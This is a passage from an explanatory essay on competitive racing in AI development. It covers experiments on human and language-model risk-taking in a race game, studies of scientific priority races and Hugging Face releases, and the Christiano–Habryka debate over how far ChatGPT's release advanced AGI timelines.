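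The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that people were not behaving as the theory predicted. Volunteers chose unsafe development 64% of the time in that version. The lower risk may not explain this result, because 69% of the people in that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. The differences between the risk levels were not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, other characteristics and the history of each race.

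### Did unsafe moves spread?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The coefficient in their fullest analysis was 0.607. The analysis works with the logarithm of the odds, so this multiplies the odds by

e^0.607 ≈ 1.8

For a volunteer who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development, the chance rises to about 65%.

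That figure depends on the method. The researchers had preregistered a kind of analysis that allows each pair of volunteers its own general tendency to play unsafe. With that kind of analysis, the coefficient is 0.282, which means the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger effect may therefore reflect pairs in which both people took many risks, regardless of what either had done in the previous round.

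People who began with an unsafe move tended to make more unsafe moves later. This link was statistically significant in a simple analysis but only borderline once the researchers included the history of the race. In that analysis, the odds of a later unsafe move were about 1.2 times as high for people who began with one. An early unsafe move may have committed people to a risky approach, or the people who made one may have been bolder from the start. Either way, the result concerns each volunteer's own moves and doesn't show that the first move influenced the rival.

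Falling behind, which the paper's title emphasises, affected people's choices less consistently than a rival's move did. When both people had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but being behind was estimated to make someone who had just played unsafe slightly less likely to do so again.

Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns establishes cause and effect, because each choice depends on both players' earlier choices. Everyone also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks alone. A stronger test would pair each person with a computer rival whose first move is chosen at random. Any later difference between people who saw a safe first move and those who saw an unsafe one would be an effect of that move.

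### What language models did in the same race

In a paper published in August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, compared how people and seven language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and from 73% to 83% for Google's three models.

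GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but no model reproduced the variety of human behaviour. When the researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, people appeared in all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but the distance between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's moves. The result for people supports the earlier finding about how they respond to rivals, but it isn't a replication because it comes from the same volunteers.

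In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often in last place (33% of the time) than in the lead (20%). But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it did so less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). Because a sentence of description reversed the apparent effect of falling behind, it would be unwise to treat such results as predictions about real executives.

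A model can also play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues separately tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly in 97% of cases, but correctly updated the state of the race in only 22% and correctly calculated expected earnings in 17%. They call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested. The study is more informative about using language models as experimental subjects than about how companies compete.

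### Races for credit in science

Scientists also race in their actual work, where more than a few pounds is at stake. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and teams often work on the same molecule without cooperating. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which also provides objective measures of quality. Researchers can therefore compare each team's speed with the quality of its work, which is much harder to do for safety testing at AI companies.

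Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that the structures with the most scientific potential attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first, as one would expect if competition caused the haste. Without that evidence, the lower quality could be explained by important structures being harder to work out. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion for the period since 1971.

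Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists weigh the benefit of improving a result against the risk that someone else will publish first. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), they found that teams who lost such races received 21% fewer citations. Suppose another month of work would raise a paper's citations by 2%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the race that month is below about 10% (2 divided by 21). A product manager deciding whether to give testers another month faces a similar choice.

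These races also suggest that a race can begin without any one competitor starting it. In Hill and Stein's account, teams compete because they can all see which structures are promising, and no one needs to release anything first. Scaling laws could similarly have drawn laboratories into a race by showing them all the same opportunity. A product can also draw in competitors if it reveals potential they had underestimated, as GPT-3 did for Google and DeepMind.

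The loser of a scientific race still publishes a paper, and better measurements can later correct an inaccurate protein structure. An AI company that launches too early may harm people before it can fix the fault. But faults in a popular chatbot become public quickly, so the company may have more to fear from a poor launch than a biologist has from an inaccurate structure.

### Early releases on Hugging Face

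A study of AI itself gives weaker evidence about quality. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) covers 66,935 adapted models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers made them from 805 original models by other people, an average of about 83 adaptations per original, and released each within a year of its original.

Liu and colleagues found that later adaptations received fewer "likes" from users, even among models with similar numbers of downloads. A 100-day delay was associated with roughly 10% fewer likes, and twice as many competing adaptations in the same week with about 4–5% fewer. Developers who want attention therefore seem to have a reason to publish quickly and avoid weeks with many competing releases.

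The penalty for lateness may partly reflect when the likes were counted. Liu and colleagues counted them on one day in February 2026, so a model released 100 days later than another had 100 fewer days to collect them. Likes also measure popularity, as the researchers acknowledge, and a hurried model can be popular. The study doesn't directly measure how carefully anyone worked, so it can't establish that competition made the models worse.

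It does show how many developers may respond to the release of a model that they can download and change. But most of them were competing to adapt an existing model, which takes far less computing power than training a new frontier model. An open-weights release can draw many developers into this kind of competition without giving any large company a reason to start its next training run sooner.

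### What carries over to AI companies

Hill and Stein's study is the most convincing evidence here that competitors cut quality when they fear someone will finish first. It uses data from real careers and an objective measure of quality, and it includes scientists who had less reason to hurry for comparison. The experiment adds some evidence that seeing one competitor take risks can lead another to do the same. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a first move, as the 2022 launch of ChatGPT may have been, could lead other companies to take more risks.

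The effect could be stronger or weaker among AI companies than among the volunteers. In the experiment, only the person who took the risk could suffer the setback. When an AI company tests too little, much of the harm may fall on the public, so the company has less reason to be careful than the volunteers had. But regulators, customers and staff may object, and managers have more time to decide than the two minutes the volunteers had.

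Companies also see less of their rivals' choices than participants in the experiment did, where every choice was labelled safe or unsafe. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google could see that the product was popular but not how thoroughly OpenAI had tested it. Google might have been responding to the loss of customers rather than to OpenAI's willingness to take risks. And if OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour about Anthropic, it was responding to a move that Anthropic never made.

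The experiment and the formal models all begin with competitors already in a race. The volunteers had a clear first round, but the AI companies had no such starting point because they had been reacting to one another for years before ChatGPT.

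## Estimates of how much time the releases cost or saved

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, two people who worried about the dangers of AI estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because of the release. Paul Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks. He had helped develop one of the techniques behind ChatGPT at OpenAI and had just published a defence of that work. Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the technique had sped up AI by removing an obstacle to selling it.

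The technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3.5, which could continue almost any text, into a chatbot that usually did what people asked and less often produced text that would embarrass the company.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka first estimated ChatGPT's effect in money, as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He thought it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found the estimate unreasonable and asked how much Habryka thought the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion of it in start-ups and other new organisations and most of the rest inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.

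Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion, or about one to two and a half weeks of a year's spending. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, which meant that much of their disagreement had been about total investment rather than ChatGPT.

An extra week's worth of money speeds up progress by less than a week, because experienced researchers are scarce and each additional dollar tends to achieve less than the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% more money makes research go 4% faster. An extra 2–5% for one year would then save three to seven days. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase of that size would save less than a week. His estimate of 1 to 4 weeks covered all of the release's effects, including those unrelated to money.

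Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would do more than average to bring AGI closer, because investors would put a good part of it into AGI rather than ordinary applications. He therefore multiplied by three to five, which turns one to two and a half weeks into about 3 to 13 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, which raised his estimate to 8 to 16 weeks. Soon afterwards, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. If he meant the weeks as well as the dollars, his range became 12 to 24 weeks.

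He had also tested the $10 billion in another way. He thought AI investment might vary by about half from year to year, and that new products caused about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that, which he considered reasonable for the most successful AI product to date. Christiano pointed out that the claim was easier to defend than this suggested. Independent causes partly cancel out, so their squares add up and not their sizes. A hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, produce a typical variation of only

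√(100 × 10²) = 100

that is, $100 billion. By this rule, ChatGPT would have to explain only about 0.6–4% of the product-related variance, the square of the typical variation.

### Would people have noticed anyway?

Their remaining disagreement was about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought it had made such an impression because people had badly underestimated language models, both how good GPT-3 was and how much OpenAI had improved it since. He argued that they would have found out before long, probably when GPT-4 came out. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the release a very destructive decision, but he objected to counting the $10 billion as money that nobody would otherwise have spent. He preferred to ask how much spending the release had moved forward, and by how long.

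His question suggests a simple calculation. If the release started a boom *d* weeks early, and AI progressed faster by a fraction *x* during those weeks because of it, then

time saved = d × x

GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public without ChatGPT, Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks requires AI to have progressed 7–27% faster during those 15 weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks requires it to have progressed about 50–110% faster, which is hard to believe because companies need months to hire people and install chips. But if the boom would otherwise have begun a year later, Habryka's estimate requires progress to have been only 15–31% faster over that year.

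GPT-4 might not have caused a boom by itself. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 for eight months without the public taking much notice, and Christiano himself attributed much of ChatGPT's success to its being a chatbot that anyone could easily try. If OpenAI had first offered GPT-4 only to developers, people might have underestimated such models for longer. But OpenAI was already building consumer prototypes, and Amodei thinks that holding back Claude gained the world only a few months. A delay of several months seems more likely than one of several years.

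Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about how soon others would have used RLHF. Habryka noted that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the people came from OpenAI. Christiano was confident that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have used RLHF or found something equally good. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

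Microsoft's Bing chatbot appeared in February and was soon giving users hostile replies. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not fit to sell, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Bing. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just done the training badly, since Bing repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

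Their disagreement reflected a more general one about history. Christiano said he tends to think that fundamentals matter more in technology, while Habryka thinks more depends on particular events. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT deserved such a large share of the credit for AI investment, then OpenAI's founding, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer would deserve large shares too, and the shares would add up to far more than the whole. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the effects of separate causes can add up to more than the total. If a company would have invested $10 billion only with both ChatGPT and Microsoft's support for OpenAI in place, removing either one removes the whole $10 billion, so the two effects add up to $20 billion.

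Habryka worried more about more companies joining the race than about the weeks lost. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading labs at the time, and he expected regulation to be harder to pass once both were racing. Another participant thought it might become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and because impressive AI products might alarm the public. Later events gave both views some support. Musk founded xAI after ChatGPT, which fits Habryka's fear, but by 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for rules.

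### What the later spending says about the $10 billion

Some people in the discussion doubted Habryka's total. One calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need about 55,000 people earning $300,000. These companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. He thought the combined total was closer to $50 billion.

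The upper end of Habryka's range looks too high. The hyperscalers' capital spending for all purposes was $154 billion in 2023, and only part of it went to AI, though that figure excludes research salaries. But a smaller total makes ChatGPT's share larger. If the world invested $150 billion in AI that year, $10 billion was nearly 7% of it, or about three and a half weeks' spending.

Habryka's figure of $10 billion now looks modest. The hyperscalers spent $87 billion more in 2024 than in 2023, and if ChatGPT caused only about 11% of that increase, it would match the figure in one year. A single release shouldn't get credit for the whole increase, or for the much larger ones that followed, because companies also had GPT-4, better chips, reasoning models and coding agents to invest in, and some feared that a rival would have more computing power. Even the money that ChatGPT did attract might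 have arrived a few months later without it.

A short delay can make a surprisingly large difference in dollars. Suppose ChatGPT did nothing except bring forward, by 15 weeks, a boom in which spending grows 64% a year, as the hyperscalers' did from 2023 to 2025. Spending at any moment is then higher by a factor of

1.64^(15/52) ≈ 1.15

In this example, about $55 billion of the $416 billion spent in 2025 would be due to ChatGPT. That is more than five times Habryka's estimate, even though the same boom would have happened 15 weeks later without it. This is a good reason to ask instead, as Christiano does, how much ChatGPT changed when the money was spent.

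### "Someone else would have done it"

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture answered Christiano's argument by objecting that research is not an efficient market in which somebody quickly seizes every opportunity. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that looked obvious to one group could go unused elsewhere. For example, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew for a few years that language models do better when asked to write out their reasoning step by step. Once the technique became widely known, laboratories began training their models to do it.

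The reply also warned that small speedups add up if every researcher excuses their own because someone else would soon have caused it. It argued that early gains compound, so a small one now could bring dangerous AI much closer.

A critic in the comments, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, showed that compounding doesn't have this effect if capability grows exponentially. Let capability C grow at a rate proportional to itself, dC/dt = kC. If a discovery suddenly multiplies C by *m*, every later level of capability arrives earlier by

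ln(m) / k

which is simply the time everyone else would have needed to make the same gain. If capability doubles every year, a 10% gain saves about seven weeks, whether the dangerous level is two years away or ten. Conjecture replied with an example about money, in which an extra $2 billion grows by 20% a year. After ten years it is worth about $12 billion. Both calculations are correct, but the second is about the size of the gap and the first about the date, and the argument over AGI is about the date.

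Another commenter suggested that Conjecture's conclusion might hold if growth is faster than exponential, as it could be if AI speeds up its own development. In the simplest such model, dC/dt = kC², a 10% gain in capability removes about 9% of the time left before capability becomes infinite. That is about eleven months if ten years remain and two months if two years remain, so earlier gains save more time. Christiano and Habryka made their estimates before AI was doing much AI research. If the speedup that METR reported at Anthropic in 2026 continues, an early push may have saved more time than either of them thought.

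Like Altman a month later, Christiano argued that delay builds up an overhang, and he thought this would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. Conjecture replied that using up an overhang is hard to distinguish from discovering new capabilities, and that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe to bring forward.

Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. A speedup of three tenths of a percent over four years would be about four days. He called this a wild guess, and he had an obvious interest in the answer being small.

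### Blaming the earlier scaling work

In a September 2025 essay, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic, argued that the decisive acceleration came well before ChatGPT. He blamed Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic. By his account, they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 faster than anyone else would have, then published papers explaining to competitors how and why to do the same. He guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years".

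Ellen's estimate is much larger than the others, but it also removes much more from history.

| Who made the estimate | What to imagine away | What would have come later | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI | AGI | A few days |
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
| Cottier | OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws | The same findings elsewhere | 6 months (1–18 months) |
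| Ellen | OpenAI as a whole | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

A product can arrive years early without AGI also arriving years early, if other developers catch up quickly in the meantime. Ellen's figure is also the least worked out of the five. He gave reasons for it but no calculation, and drew heavily on Hao's history of OpenAI.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but he did not offer a different estimate. One of Anthropic's first investors, whom the essay criticised for helping the company, wrote that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He accepted that it was fair to criticise him for investing in a technology he feared.

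Another commenter argued that progress would have been faster after a later start, because chips would have improved in the meantime. The falling cost of training partly supports this, since many more companies can afford a run of a given size a few years later. Ellen replied that the boom after ChatGPT had increased investment in chips, so they would have improved more slowly without it. That is probably true of chips made since 2023, but training costs had been falling for years before then.

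### Google and China without OpenAI

Ellen's "few years" depends on nobody else having taken OpenAI's place, and Google was the most obvious candidate. As evidence that Google wouldn't have, he cites its refusal of Dean's proposal for one giant model, and says it had refrained from training on copyrighted text. Gopher and PaLM are evidence against this, but both came after GPT-2, so they can't show what Google would have done if OpenAI had never existed.

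Without ChatGPT, a public chatbot might have taken longer to arrive than the model behind it, because Google would have had less reason to overcome its worries about LaMDA. The estimate of "at least a few years" is therefore believable for the chatbot, though still a guess. It is less believable for the models, since Google already had the chips and was using BERT in its search engine.

The case that China would have pursued large models anyway is weaker. Hao argues that Chinese companies would not have done so on their own, and the dates are consistent with that. In 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence introduced Wu Dao 1.0, described at the time as China's first large-scale pretrained model. One publication asked in a headline whether it was "China's GPT-3".

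Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for early essays on scaling, doubted in November 2024 that America had to accelerate or lose to China. He told readers to check in six months where the latest result that "everyone is rushing to imitate" had come from. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its method, which developers everywhere could build on. By that test China did better than his scepticism implied. But R1 followed OpenAI's o1, and Fortune (2026) describes it as "a few steps behind" the American models of its time.

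Chinese companies have therefore shown that they can follow quickly, but not that they would have gone first. If followers need only months, an early release might even speed up development more, because each advance soon has more companies working on the next one. We also don't know what these companies would have done with several more years and no American model to follow.

### Time is not the only cost

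Estimates in weeks don't measure how carefully companies use the time they have. If a release makes ten companies cut their safety tests, AGI may arrive on the same date but be more dangerous. Habryka's worry about less careful competitors was partly about this, although he also included race effects in his estimate of 8 to 16 weeks.

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in late 2025 gave such competition, listed as "competitive dynamics", an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. That tied it for the highest of 24 AI risks, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%.

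With practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts' estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk on the list. They apparently thought people could do a good deal about competition even after it had begun. These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies, and each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be. The experts were also not asked how the competition had started.
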